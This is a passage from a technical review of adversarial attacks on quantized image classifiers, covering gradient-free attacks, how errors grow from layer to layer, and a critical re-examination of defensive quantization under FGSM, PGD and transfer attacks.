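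Therefore only the 16%, not the 11%, is a bound on robustness within the budget of 0.03. Even the 16% probably overstates the network's robustness, because Bernhard and colleagues averaged over only 128 random lists per step, a 64th of the number Uesato and colleagues used. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the fully binarized network kept 79% accuracy under BIM, 40% under SPSA and 6% under Carlini-Wagner. With more queries, SPSA might have reduced accuracy to well below 40%.

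### Why ZOO fails

ZOO fooled the full-precision network and all the networks with only quantized weights on every image. Against the network with 2-bit weights and activations, it lowered accuracy only from 87% to 83%. SPSA reduced that network's accuracy to 0%, so someone who relied on ZOO because it needs no gradient would have wrongly concluded that the network was very robust.

Bernhard and colleagues explain that a tiny probe usually leaves a rounded activation on the same step, so both queries return the same output and the estimated slope is zero. Occasionally the activation crosses a threshold, and the estimate becomes very large.

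A rough calculation shows how often each happens. Suppose the network has 2-bit activations spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a typical first-layer weight is 0.05. Bernhard and colleagues don't give ZOO's probe size, but with the original 0.0001, the two queries differ by 0.0002 in one pixel value. This moves an activation by 0.00001 before rounding, which carries it across a threshold about 3 times in 100,000. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel value affects 9 × 128 = 1,152 first-layer activations, so only about 3.5% of probes cross any threshold. When one does, the activation jumps by 1/3 instead of moving by 0.00001, and the estimated slope along that path is about 33,000 times too large. The estimates are correct on average, but a useful average would require an enormous number of them.

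SPSA's probe is 100 times larger and shifts every pixel. Under the same assumptions, more than a thousand first-layer activations cross a threshold between the two queries. Their jumps partly average out, and the difference in loss reflects the staircase's overall slope.

ZOO's few successes against the coarsest networks fit this explanation. Against the networks with 1-bit and 2-bit activations, its successful perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 0.10 to 0.13, compared with 0.72 at full precision. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.05 to 0.06. Changing only four or five pixel values by that amount would give a perturbation of about the same length, compared with about 64 pixel values at full precision. Most probes probably returned zero, so ZOO changed few pixels and succeeded only on images that were already close to being misclassified. This seems more likely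 than Bernhard and colleagues' suggestion that ZOO estimates the gradient better than the straight-through estimator does near these images.

### Choosing the probe size and the loss

A gradient-free attack is a fair test of a quantized network only if its queries can detect the effect of a perturbation. The probe, meaning the change made to the input in each query, must be large enough to move many activations across thresholds but smaller than the perturbation budget, because the attacker needs the slope within that budget. For a budget of 0.031, the probe size of 0.01 used by Uesato and colleagues is a sensible starting point. ZOO's probe of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so a device that accepts only ordinary image files would round it away before it reached the network.

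Evaluators can check the probe size before running the attack. If many pairs of queries return exactly the same loss, the probe is too small. If two separate batches of random lists give very different slopes, the attack needs more lists or a larger probe. It is safest to try several probe sizes, count the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds, and increase the number of lists until accuracy stops falling.

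A saturated softmax can make the cross-entropy so flat that even a larger probe may not help, so the loss should be the margin between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. If the attacker sees only probabilities, the difference between their logarithms, which ZOO uses, gives the same margin unless the system rounds the probabilities too coarsely. If the system returns only the predicted label, the evaluator needs an attack that works from labels alone.

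ZOO fooled the full-precision network on every image but failed against rounded activations. An evaluator should therefore first try the attack on an undefended network with the same rounding, as Carlini and colleagues advise.

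## How errors grow from layer to layer

A network with quantized activations rounds its signals at every layer, so if the first rounding doesn't remove a perturbation, later layers round it again. Some researchers argue that this makes quantized networks easier to fool, because the difference between the clean and the attacked signal grows from layer to layer and rounding makes it grow faster. They call this growth "error amplification".

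Discussions of error amplification often mix two kinds of error. One is the attacker's perturbation, which a network's layers can enlarge even at full precision. The other is rounding error, which occurs even when the image is unaltered.

### Growth at full precision

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, described errors growing from layer to layer in networks without quantization. They trained a denoising network to remove adversarial perturbations from ImageNet photographs before classification. The attacker knew the classifier but not the denoiser. With a perturbation budget of 16, a denoiser trained to restore the original pixels cut the average pixel difference by about 62%, but the classifier's accuracy barely changed (13.8%, against 14.4% without the denoiser).

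To find out why, they compared the signals for the clean image x and the altered image x′ at each layer l:

Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

Here fₗ is the output of layer l, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. On average over 30 images, the perturbation that remained after denoising grew steadily through the network. At the last layer, it was almost as large as the perturbation without a denoiser, and much larger than the effect of random noise.

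These results depend on the perturbation's direction as well as its size. Liao and colleagues trained another denoiser to restore the class scores instead of the pixels. Its images differed from the originals by more than the attacked images did, yet accuracy rose to 69.2%. The layers enlarge perturbations that point in certain directions. An attacker looks for these directions, while random noise rarely has much of its length along them.

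### A bound for rounded layers

To see how much rounding can add, let e be the Euclidean distance between the clean and the attacked signal when they enter a layer. Suppose the layer enlarges distances by at most a factor of L, its Lipschitz constant, and then rounds its n outputs with step Δ. Rounding shifts each output by up to half a step. In the worst case, it shifts the clean and the attacked value in opposite directions, which adds Δ to their difference. If this happens to all n outputs, the Euclidean distance grows by Δ√n, so

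new distance ≤ L · e + Δ√n

Clamping doesn't affect the bound, because it never moves two numbers farther apart. For k layers with the same L, Δ and n, and an input perturbation of length e₀, repeating the step gives

eₖ ≤ Lᵏ · e₀ + Δ√n · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

The first term is the attacker's perturbation, and the second is the rounding error, which later layers also enlarge. If L is 1.5, ten layers multiply the attacker's perturbation by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, and the rounding terms add up to about 113Δ√n. If L is 1, the perturbation keeps its size, and the rounding terms add up to 10Δ√n.

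The table applies this to ten layers, each with 3,072 values in the range 0 to 6. The attacker changes every pixel value by 0.031, which gives a perturbation of length 1.72.

| Precision | L | Attacker's perturbation | Rounding terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 | 1.7 | 13 |
| 8 bits | 1.5 | 99 | 148 |
| 3 bits | 1 | 1.7 | 475 |
| 3 bits | 1.5 | 99 | 5,384 |

Two signals of 3072 values between 0 and 6 can't be more than 6 × √3072 ≈ 333 apart, so both 3-bit bounds are useless. They are so high because they cover the worst case, in which every value at every layer lies next to a threshold and crosses it.

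Reducing L can't remove the rounding term, because rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. With the 3-bit step of 0.857, the values 2.142 and 2.144 round to 1.714 and 2.571, so rounding enlarges their difference about 430 times. This factor grows without limit as the two values approach the rounding threshold from opposite sides. If L is 0.5, ten layers shrink the attacker's perturbation by a factor of 1,024, but the rounding terms still add up to almost 2Δ√n. Lin and colleagues bound a network's total amplification by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all its layers, and their defense, described in the next section, keeps these constants small. This bound holds only for the network without its rounding steps.

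*A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks* (Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry, 2019) calculates the average case for very wide networks with random weights. With activations of −1 and +1 and no bias terms, two signals with correlation C have a correlation of (2/π) · arcsin(C) one layer later. A correlation of 0.99 therefore falls to 0.91 after one layer, 0.73 after two and 0.52 after three. The slope of this function is infinite at C = 1, so the more similar two signals are, the larger the factor by which a layer increases the difference between them. More activation levels slow this growth, and the depth over which the network preserves information about its inputs increases roughly as N¹·⁸², where N is the number of levels. These results describe untrained networks, and training can make the growth faster or slower.

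### Measurements in trained networks

Lin and colleagues measured the growth in networks trained on CIFAR-10, using FGSM to create the perturbations. Their measure is the normalized distance

D = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A and A′ are a layer's activations for the clean and the attacked image, and the bars stand for Euclidean length. They computed it for 128 images after the first convolutional layer, with and without rounding the activations to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance for budgets below about 3 and enlarged it for budgets above that. The paper's text gives the network as a Wide ResNet, a wider version of the ResNet design, while the caption of the plot gives VGG-16.

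In VGG-16, the normalized distance also grew with depth, and it grew more at lower precision. Lin and colleagues explain that rounding can remove a small perturbation in the image, but that the perturbation becomes too large to remove in deeper layers. But their first measurement suggests that rounding does harm earlier, since at the usual budget of 8 it already enlarges the distance after a single layer.

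They then tested accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 8. With 5-bit activations, VGG-16 lost 25.3 points compared with full precision and the Wide ResNet lost 9.2, although neither lost much accuracy on clean images. These are the Wide ResNet's results at each precision:

| Activations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 41% |
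| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 32% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 20% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 15% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 21% |

Accuracy under attack falls much faster than clean accuracy as precision drops from 5 bits to 2. The 1-bit network classifies poorly even without an attack, so its accuracy under attack is of little use for judging robustness.

### Why rounding helped against small perturbations

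It is surprising that rounding reduced any perturbations. An earlier section showed that if values are spread evenly between thresholds, rounding enlarges the smallest perturbations by the greatest factor.

The many zero activations probably don't explain why rounding reduces the distance, even though zero is an allowed value half a step from the nearest threshold. ReLU6 turns every negative value into zero, but many of these values are so far below zero that they stay at zero under attack. They add nothing to the distance, with or without rounding. Suppose the values entering ReLU6 follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that half of them become zero. If the attack raises each value by 0.1, 3-bit rounding still makes the root-mean-square change about 2.9 times as large, the same factor as for evenly spread values.

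A cluster just above zero could explain the result better. Suppose 95% of the active values lie between 0 and 0.2, the other 5% are spread evenly over the range, and the first threshold is at 0.43. If the attack raises every value by 0.2, the whole cluster still rounds to zero, and the root-mean-square change falls from 0.2 to 0.09. If it raises every value by 0.4, most of the cluster crosses the threshold, and the change rises from 0.4 to 0.78. This matches the pattern Lin and colleagues found. It also predicts that rounding enlarges very small perturbations. A shift of 0.02 becomes 0.03, because a few of the evenly spread values cross a threshold and change by a full step.

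Lin and colleagues don't report how the activations were distributed, so this explanation is untested. If they trained the network with rounding, training may also have moved the activations away from the thresholds. A histogram of the distances between activations and their nearest thresholds would help settle the question.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for the accuracy losses comes from one single-step attack on two networks and one dataset. But Lin and colleagues found the same trend when they crafted the adversarial examples on a separate VGG-16, so the losses don't depend on the quality of the quantized network's own gradients.

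However, the full-precision Wide ResNet had only 1% accuracy under PGD with the same budget of 8, so quantization could hardly lower it further. A budget of 2 would allow a better comparison, because the full-precision network kept 56% accuracy under PGD. Lin and colleagues give no PGD result for an ordinary quantized network at that budget.

Bernhard and colleagues found no such loss in networks with 2-bit to 4-bit weights and activations. The CIFAR-10 results in the previous section are weak evidence, because even the full-precision network had only 12% accuracy under FGSM. The SVHN results are more informative because the full-precision network had 29% accuracy under FGSM, high enough for a loss to show. The quantized networks had 37% to 40%. Under SPSA, the full-precision network had 1% accuracy and the quantized ones had 4% to 14%. The two studies used different networks and quantization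 methods, so each finding could be correct for the networks tested.

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021) found the opposite pattern in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*. They rounded the weights of a small MNIST network to between 1 and 10 bits and attacked it with FGSM. Lower precision reduced accuracy when the perturbation budget was below about 0.01 and improved it at larger budgets. They explain that precise weights let a network draw tighter boundaries between classes, which helps on clean images but leaves less room for perturbations. Their network had only one hidden layer, so errors had little depth over which to grow. They also name gradient masking as a possible reason for some of the apparent robustness.

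Reviews haven't resolved the conflict. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that quantization without adversarial training has both helped and hurt robustness. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) traces the disagreement to differences in procedure, especially whether researchers trained for robustness and at what stage of quantization they did so.

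### The error in rounded weights

Rounding the weights causes a different kind of error. If W is a layer's weight matrix, E the change from rounding it, x the clean input and r the perturbation, then the output differs from the original network's clean output by

(W + E)(x + r) − Wx = Wr + Ex + Er

The first term is the attacker's effect on the original layer, the second is the rounding error on a clean image, and the third is the interaction between them. The weights of 0.83 and −0.41 in the previous section round to 1 and −0.5, so E is (0.17, −0.09). If both inputs are 0.5 and the attacker changes them by +0.03 and −0.03, the three terms are 0.037, 0.040 and 0.008.

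*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) proposes the norm of E as a measure of the damage. This norm is the largest factor by which E can stretch an input, so the rounding error Ex is never longer than the norm times the length of x. Computing it requires only the weights.

Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, use the norm to choose each layer's precision. They start at 1 bit and add bits until the norm of E falls below a limit and the norm of the rounded weights is at most 110% of the original weights' norm. The limit for E is 0.3 if the original weights have a norm below 3, and 1.5 otherwise. They chose these values by experiment. The table shows results for an adversarially trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

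| Weights | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3% | 46.8% |
| 3 bits, evenly spaced values | 19.8% | 17.7% |
| 3 bits, logarithmically spaced values | 33.9% | 28.5% |
| 2 to 4 bits, chosen for each layer | 81.8% | 48.6% |

Uniform 3-bit rounding does most of its damage on clean images, where accuracy falls by more than 50 points. The norm of E therefore seems to measure general harm to the network. This also follows from the equation. If the clean and the attacked image both pass through the rounded layer, the term Ex cancels and their outputs differ by (W + E)r. The attacker benefits only if W + E stretches the perturbation r more than W does.

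In the layers where the third and fourth networks in the table differ, the average norm of E was 0.26 for both, but its standard deviation fell from 0.39 in the third to 0.13 in the fourth. This suggests that a few layers with large errors caused most of the harm. Layers also contribute unequally to the growth of an attack, so using a single value of L for every layer is a simplification. *QUANOS* (2020) measured how strongly an adversarial perturbation changed each layer of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and found the highest values in layers 5 and 7.

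### Why rounding errors are less harmful than attacks

Unlike an attack, rounding errors are not designed to cause a mistake, but *Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks Through the Lens of Partial Differential Equations* (2021) argues that they could do as much harm because they enter at every layer. The paper compares them with the round-off errors of a simulation that advances in small time steps. Each error is harmless alone, but in an unstable system the errors grow until they ruin the result.

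At the output, however, an error of a given size does far less harm if its direction is random. *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network* (2017) gives the length of the smallest change to the class scores that alters a prediction as the winning class's lead divided by √2. If the lead is 4, an attacker needs a change of length 2.83, lowering the top score by 2 and raising the runner-up's by 2. A random change of the same length, spread over ten classes, would close that gap less than once in a thousand tries.

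### Tests up to 2026

*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) is the most detailed test of how random errors grow. Tarawneh added noise to every weight matrix and activation, in proportion to its typical size, and measured how much the output probabilities changed per unit of noise. This ratio, the amplification G, predicts how much noise a network can tolerate. In 13 trained designs, accuracy fell halfway to chance at a noise level of about 1.45/G.

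In plain fully connected networks, G grew roughly with the square root of depth. This is much slower than the worst-case bound allows, because independent errors partly cancel. Ten independent errors of equal size add up to about √10 ≈ 3.2 times one error, instead of 10 times. In most of the trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, G stayed about the same or fell slightly with depth. In the language model GPT-2, it fell from 7.3 in the 12-layer version to 3.4 in the 48-layer version, but the deeper versions are also wider, which may be the reason.

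These results contradict the idea that rounding errors inevitably build up in deep networks. But they provide little evidence about attacks, because random noise isn't chosen to point in the directions that the layers amplify most. Tarawneh trained only small networks and didn't test batch normalization, which both networks in Lin and colleagues' study probably used. In the CIFAR-10 networks, real rounding errors were also up to about twice as harmful as random noise of the same size.

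Huang and colleagues apply the amplification argument to language models. They write that small rounding errors usually cancel out, but that an adversarial perturbation combines with them and grows over dozens of layers until the model gives a wrong or unsafe answer. Tarawneh looked for this cancellation in fully connected and convolutional networks at 6 bits and found almost none. Language models may behave differently, and neither result shows what happens to rounding errors during an attack.

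Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, found that rounding a model's weights can reduce accuracy more on damaged images than on clean ones, even when no attacker caused the damage. When they rounded the weights of a small vision transformer to 4 bits, its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.9% on clean ImageNet photographs, and from 39.5% to 33.8% on photographs with a severe change in contrast, the worst case they report. A ResNet-50 lost almost no accuracy, but its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, so most of its weights apparently kept their full precision.

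The transformer's results resemble those of Lin and colleagues, with little loss on clean images and more on altered ones. But this pattern can arise even if errors don't grow from layer to layer. The correct class usually has a smaller lead on an altered image, so a rounding error of the same size will change more predictions.

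## Defensive quantization

Lin and colleagues found that rounding shrank small perturbations inside a network and enlarged larger ones. Their method, defensive quantization, adds a penalty during training that discourages each layer from enlarging the distance between two inputs. The penalty is meant to keep perturbations small enough at every layer for rounding to remove them. They conclude that a network trained this way is more robust when quantized than at full precision.

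### From a bound to a penalty

If one layer can at most double a distance and the next can at most triple it, the two together can enlarge it at most 6 times. A network's Lipschitz constant is therefore no larger than the product of its layers' constants:

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) · Lip(φ₂) · … · Lip(φₗ)

If each of 28 layers has a constant of 1.1, the product is about 14. If no layer has a constant above 1, the product can't exceed 1 either, however deep the network is. Lin and colleagues call such a network non-expansive.

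The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles one signal and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave both signals unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant instead is impractical because the problem is NP-hard, as *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes.

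According to *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018), most activation functions and pooling layers have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, so a network's constant depends mostly on its weights. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant for Euclidean distances is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value.

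Lin and colleagues consider it too expensive to compute singular values throughout training. They use a shortcut from Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*. If the rows of W are orthonormal, meaning that they are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, then all its singular values are 1. The training loss therefore becomes

loss = cross-entropy + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

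where the sum runs over the layers, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a square matrix, each singular value s adds (s² − 1)² to the squared norm. That is 9 for s = 2, 0 for s = 1 and 0.56 for s = 0.5. The penalty thus also pushes small singular values up, which the bound doesn't require. Gouk and colleagues use a milder rule that scales down a layer's weights only when its constant exceeds a chosen limit.

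The main experiments use Wide ResNets, whose blocks add their input x to the output F(x) of their own layers. Even if F has a constant of 1, this sum can have a constant of 2. A 28-layer Wide ResNet has 12 such blocks, which could together enlarge a distance 2¹² = 4,096 times. Like Cisse and colleagues, Lin and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average:

output = α₁ · x + α₂ · F(x), with α₁ + α₂ = 1 and neither weight negative

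If F has a constant of at most 1, so does the average. The network learns the two weights, and a projection corrects them after every training step. For example, if a step leaves them at 0.7 and 0.5, the projection moves them to 0.6 and 0.4.

The rest is ordinary quantization. Batch normalization rescales the signals after each convolution, then the network applies ReLU6 and rounds the result to between 1 and 5 bits. Lin and colleagues describe rounding only the activations, so the weights apparently keep their full precision.

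### Where the penalty departs from the theory

Lin and colleagues want the rows of W to be orthonormal, but their penalty uses WᵀW, which contains the inner products of the columns. If a matrix has more columns than rows, its columns can't all be perpendicular. The weights of most convolutional layers have this shape. For a layer with 160 input channels and 160 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, the method reshapes the weights into a matrix with 160 rows and 160 × 9 = 1,440 columns. The squared norm in the penalty therefore can't fall below 1,440 − 160 = 1,280.

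This flaw is harmless. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the row and column versions of the penalty differ only by a constant if the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For example, a matrix with the single row (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, has a row penalty of 0 and a column penalty of 1. Since a constant doesn't change the gradient, training pushes the weights toward orthonormal rows either way.

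Reshaping the weights causes a more serious problem. The reshaped matrix describes what the filters do to a single window of the image, but the windows overlap, so with 3 by 3 filters each input value can affect nine output positions. If all nine weights of a filter are 1/3, its row has length √(9 × 1/9) = 1 and meets the condition. But if every input value is 1, the filter outputs 9 × 1/3 = 3 everywhere except at the edges. The layer's true constant is therefore close to 3, and ten such layers could enlarge a distance almost 60,000 times.

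Cisse and colleagues correct for the overlap by dividing the layer's output. In their one-dimensional example, the divisor is the square root of the filter's width, and for a 3 by 3 filter it would be 3. Lin and colleagues don't mention this step.

Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms for randomly chosen filters, rather than contrived ones, and got very different results every time. *On regularization for a convolutional kernel in neural networks* (2019) also notes that constraining the reshaped weights has no clear effect on the convolution's actual matrix. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) computed the true singular values of a pretrained ResNet and found that most layers had at least 10,000 values of 1 or more.

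For a convolution to be orthogonal, each filter must also be perpendicular to shifted copies of itself and of the other filters. The filter of thirds does not meet this condition. When it shifts by one pixel, it overlaps its original position in six places, so the product is 6 × 1/9 ≈ 0.67 instead of 0. Wang and colleagues penalize such nonzero products directly, which adds 9% to training time. According to *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the target also depends on the layer's shape. If a convolution adds channels without shrinking the image, only the columns of its matrix can be orthonormal.

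Better orthogonality may still not make a network robust. When Wang and colleagues ran a black-box attack on CIFAR-100 networks, it took 46,000 queries to reach a 90% success rate with their penalty and 27,000 without it. But by the end of the attack, accuracy had fallen to 5.5% with the penalty and 3.5% without it.

Batch normalization further weakens the link between the penalty and the bound. It divides each channel by its standard deviation σ and multiplies it by a learned scale γ. As Gouk and colleagues point out, its Lipschitz constant is the largest |γ/σ| in the layer. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1, differences in that channel become ten times larger. The penalty doesn't limit γ, and it can't control the overall size of the signal through the weights, because halving all the weights in a layer also halves σ and leaves the normalized output unchanged.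 The penalty can still make a layer's singular values more equal.

Even a truly non-expansive network would have only a modest guarantee at the usual budget. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. The correct class's lead over any other class could then shrink by at most √2 × 1.74 ≈ 2.46, so images with a larger lead would be safe. Cisse and colleagues derive a similar bound for the average loss, which could also rise by at most 2.46. But guessing among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so that bound does not rule out an attack that makes the network no better than guessing. Neither guarantee covers the rounding steps, which have no finite Lipschitz constant.

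### Results under the one-step attack

The main experiment trains 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacks them with white-box FGSM at a budget of 8. The table gives their accuracy under attack. The last column shows the average accuracy of the five quantized networks in each row.

| Penalty β | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | Average, 1–5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
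| Plain training | 39.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 16.2% |
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% | 40.7% |
| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% | 45.7% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 50.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the Lipschitz control rather than quantization. At full precision, defensive training raises accuracy by 9.8 points, from 39.3% to 49.1%. Quantization then adds at most 2.7 points, and that figure comes from comparing the best of five quantized networks with a single full-precision one. On average, quantization lowers accuracy by 1.1 points with the weakest penalty, makes no difference with the middle one and raises accuracy by 1.8 points with the strongest.

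Lin and colleagues write that fewer bits give better robustness because coarser rounding removes larger perturbations. The results with the weakest penalty fit this explanation, since accuracy fell steadily from 43.2% at 1 bit to 39.3% at 5 bits. With the strongest penalty, however, the 5-bit network did best.

The improvement over plain quantization is much larger, especially at 1 bit, where accuracy under attack rises from 9.0% to 51.3%. The plain 1-bit network had only 42.0% accuracy on clean images, and even the weakest penalty raised this to 95.2%, so much of the 1-bit improvement under attack comes from fixing a network that had not trained properly.

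Lin and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes training easier by keeping activations within the quantizer's range. To test this, they trained 4-bit networks with activations clipped at either 1 or 6. The two versions can compute the same functions, because neighboring layers can absorb the factor of 6. With plain training, clean accuracy was 93.49% with a limit of 1 and 94.41% with a limit of 6. The gap nearly disappeared with defensive quantization, which gave 95.14% and 95.09%.

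This explanation fits the 1-bit result less well. If the only allowed values are 0 and 6, an activation must exceed 3 to avoid being rounded to 0. If batch normalization gives the activations a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only about one in 740 does, and a smaller spread would make this rarer. The weighted averages in the residual blocks may have helped instead, since the plain networks don't have them. Lin and colleagues don't report results for a network with the averages but no penalty.

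Cisse and colleagues tested the two changes separately, on full-precision networks under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, when the perturbation's norm was about 2.2% of the image's, an ordinary network had 67.21% accuracy. The orthogonality constraint alone lowered this to 61.38%, and adding the weighted averages raised it to 69.10%. With smaller perturbations, both changes improved accuracy.

Defensive training also improved clean accuracy at full precision, from 94.8% to 95.9% with the strongest penalty. Gouk and colleagues' Lipschitz constraint similarly raised the clean accuracy of a VGG-19 with batch normalization from 90.45% to 93.25% on CIFAR-10. Limiting the Lipschitz constant seems to regularize a network usefully whether or not it makes the network robust.

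### Whether the gradients are masked

Lin and colleagues give two reasons for ruling out gradient masking. They compute gradients with the straight-through estimator, so rounding doesn't make them zero. They also attack the networks with images crafted on a separate VGG-16, and the results follow the same trends as those of the white-box attack.

Neither reason is conclusive. Gupta and Ajanthan found vanishing gradients in fully binarized networks that used the same estimator. If a white-box attack and a transfer attack are both weak, their results can agree even though both miss most adversarial examples.

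A later experiment in the same paper includes stronger attacks. It uses 1-bit activations and a β of 0.002, which had given the best accuracy under FGSM in a test at 4 bits. The comparison network appears to be the plain full-precision one, because its accuracy matches the first row of the table above. The differences therefore combine the effects of the penalty, the weighted averages and the rounding. These are the CIFAR-10 results without adversarial training:

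| Attack | Plain, budget 2 | Defensive, budget 2 | Plain, budget 8 | Defensive, budget 8 | Plain, budget 16 | Defensive, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59% | 68% | 39% | 53% | 29% | 42% |
| R+FGSM | 72% | 77% | 37% | 50% | 17% | 30% |
| PGD | 56% | 62% | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM, transferred from VGG-16 | 88% | 84% | 63% | 59% | 36% | 40% |
| PGD, transferred from VGG-16 | 90% | 87% | 64% | 50% | 42% | 27% |

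R+FGSM first moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then applies FGSM with the other half. PGD takes steps of size 1, with 2 steps for a budget of 2, 10 for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16.

At a perturbation budget of 8, defensive quantization raises accuracy by 14 percentage points under FGSM but only 3 under PGD. Accuracy under PGD is then 4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the network has practically no robustness at this budget. For at least 49% of the test images, FGSM missed adversarial examples that PGD found in ten small steps.

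The PGD result also supports Lin and colleagues' view that the gradients can't be badly masked, since an attack that follows them almost always succeeds. Even with unmasked gradients, though, the FGSM figures aren't a good measure of robustness, because curvature in the loss can be enough to make a single large step fail.

There is a slight sign that the method makes this single step less reliable. At a budget of 16, the defensive network had 40% accuracy on transferred FGSM images and 42% under white-box FGSM. For the plain network, the white-box attack was stronger, as expected, leaving 29% accuracy compared with 36% for the transferred images.

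The results on transferred PGD images contradict the claim that the method consistently improves black-box robustness. At a budget of 8, the plain network had 64% accuracy on these images and the defensive one had 50%. The defensive network may be more vulnerable to them, or it may resemble the VGG-16 more closely, which would help attacks transfer. On SVHN, the same attack left the plain network with 58% accuracy and the defensive one with 60%.

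The best evidence of robustness without adversarial training is at a perturbation budget of 2, where accuracy under PGD rose from 56% to 62%. But this attack takes only two steps of size 1 from a random starting point. Even if both steps go in the right direction, it uses only about three quarters of the budget on average. A longer attack would probably lower both figures, and the difference between them might disappear.

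### Combining the method with adversarial training

The method's gains are most credible when it is combined with adversarial training. Lin and colleagues trained networks on R+FGSM or PGD examples with randomly varying perturbation budgets of up to 16. They avoided FGSM examples because training on them caused severe gradient masking. A network trained on FGSM examples had 94% accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 52% on transferred FGSM images.

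The table gives results for a budget of 8.

| Images | Adversarial training | Defensive quantization | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD, transferred from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | R+FGSM | No | 91.6% | 43% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | R+FGSM | Yes | 94.0% | 50% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | No | 86.6% | 44% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | Yes | 87.5% | 50% | 86% |
| SVHN | R+FGSM | No | 96.6% | 30% | 83% |
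| SVHN | R+FGSM | Yes | 96.6% | 47% | 89% |

With PGD training, defensive quantization raises accuracy under white-box PGD by 6 points without reducing clean accuracy. The results also lack one warning sign of gradient masking, since white-box PGD is much stronger than the transfer attack. On SVHN, the gain is 17 points. Combining the method with feature squeezing instead of adversarial training left only 6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

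These results don't show that quantization contributed to the gains, because no full-precision network had both adversarial training and the penalty. In the paper's re-test of tanh activations, 2-bit rounding with ReLU6 and no penalty slightly lowered accuracy under PGD, so the penalty and the weighted averages are the more likely causes.

The gains could also shrink under a stronger attack. Running PGD for longer lowered the accuracy of Mądry's network by about four points, and defensive quantization with PGD training gains only six. Lin and colleagues attacked both networks in their comparison with the same ten steps, so a longer attack might lower both equally. But only the quantized network has 1-bit activations, which can mislead gradient attacks. In ARBiBench, an adversarially trained binarized network looked robust under PGD but did far worse under Square Attack. That network had binary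 weights too, so defensive quantization may not have the same weakness, but Lin and colleagues ran no attack that could reveal it.

Adding Lipschitz control to adversarial training doesn't always improve robustness. Cisse and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks on one-step adversarial examples and attacked them with FGSM, using perturbations whose norm was about 2.2% of the image's. The ordinary network had 51.78% accuracy and the full Parseval network had 39.56%. With smaller perturbations, the Parseval network was more accurate than the ordinary one.

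### Later tests and related methods

No one appears to have published a test of defensive quantization against AutoAttack, Square Attack or another strong adaptive attack. Gupta and Ajanthan's temperature-scaled PGD would be a useful test of the adversarially trained version, but they applied it to networks quantized by other methods.

Farkya and colleagues come closest to re-testing defensive quantization. They compare their randomly rounded network with its published FGSM result at 4 bits. Their network had 50.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.8% for defensive quantization, but its clean accuracy was lower (89.4% compared with 95.8%). They report that they could not reproduce the method on other datasets and attacks. They also describe it as using singular value decomposition, which Lin and colleagues avoid, so they may not have implemented the same method.

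*Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023) cites defensive quantization alongside a method that limits the size of adversarial gradients and calls the robustness of quantized networks relatively underexplored.

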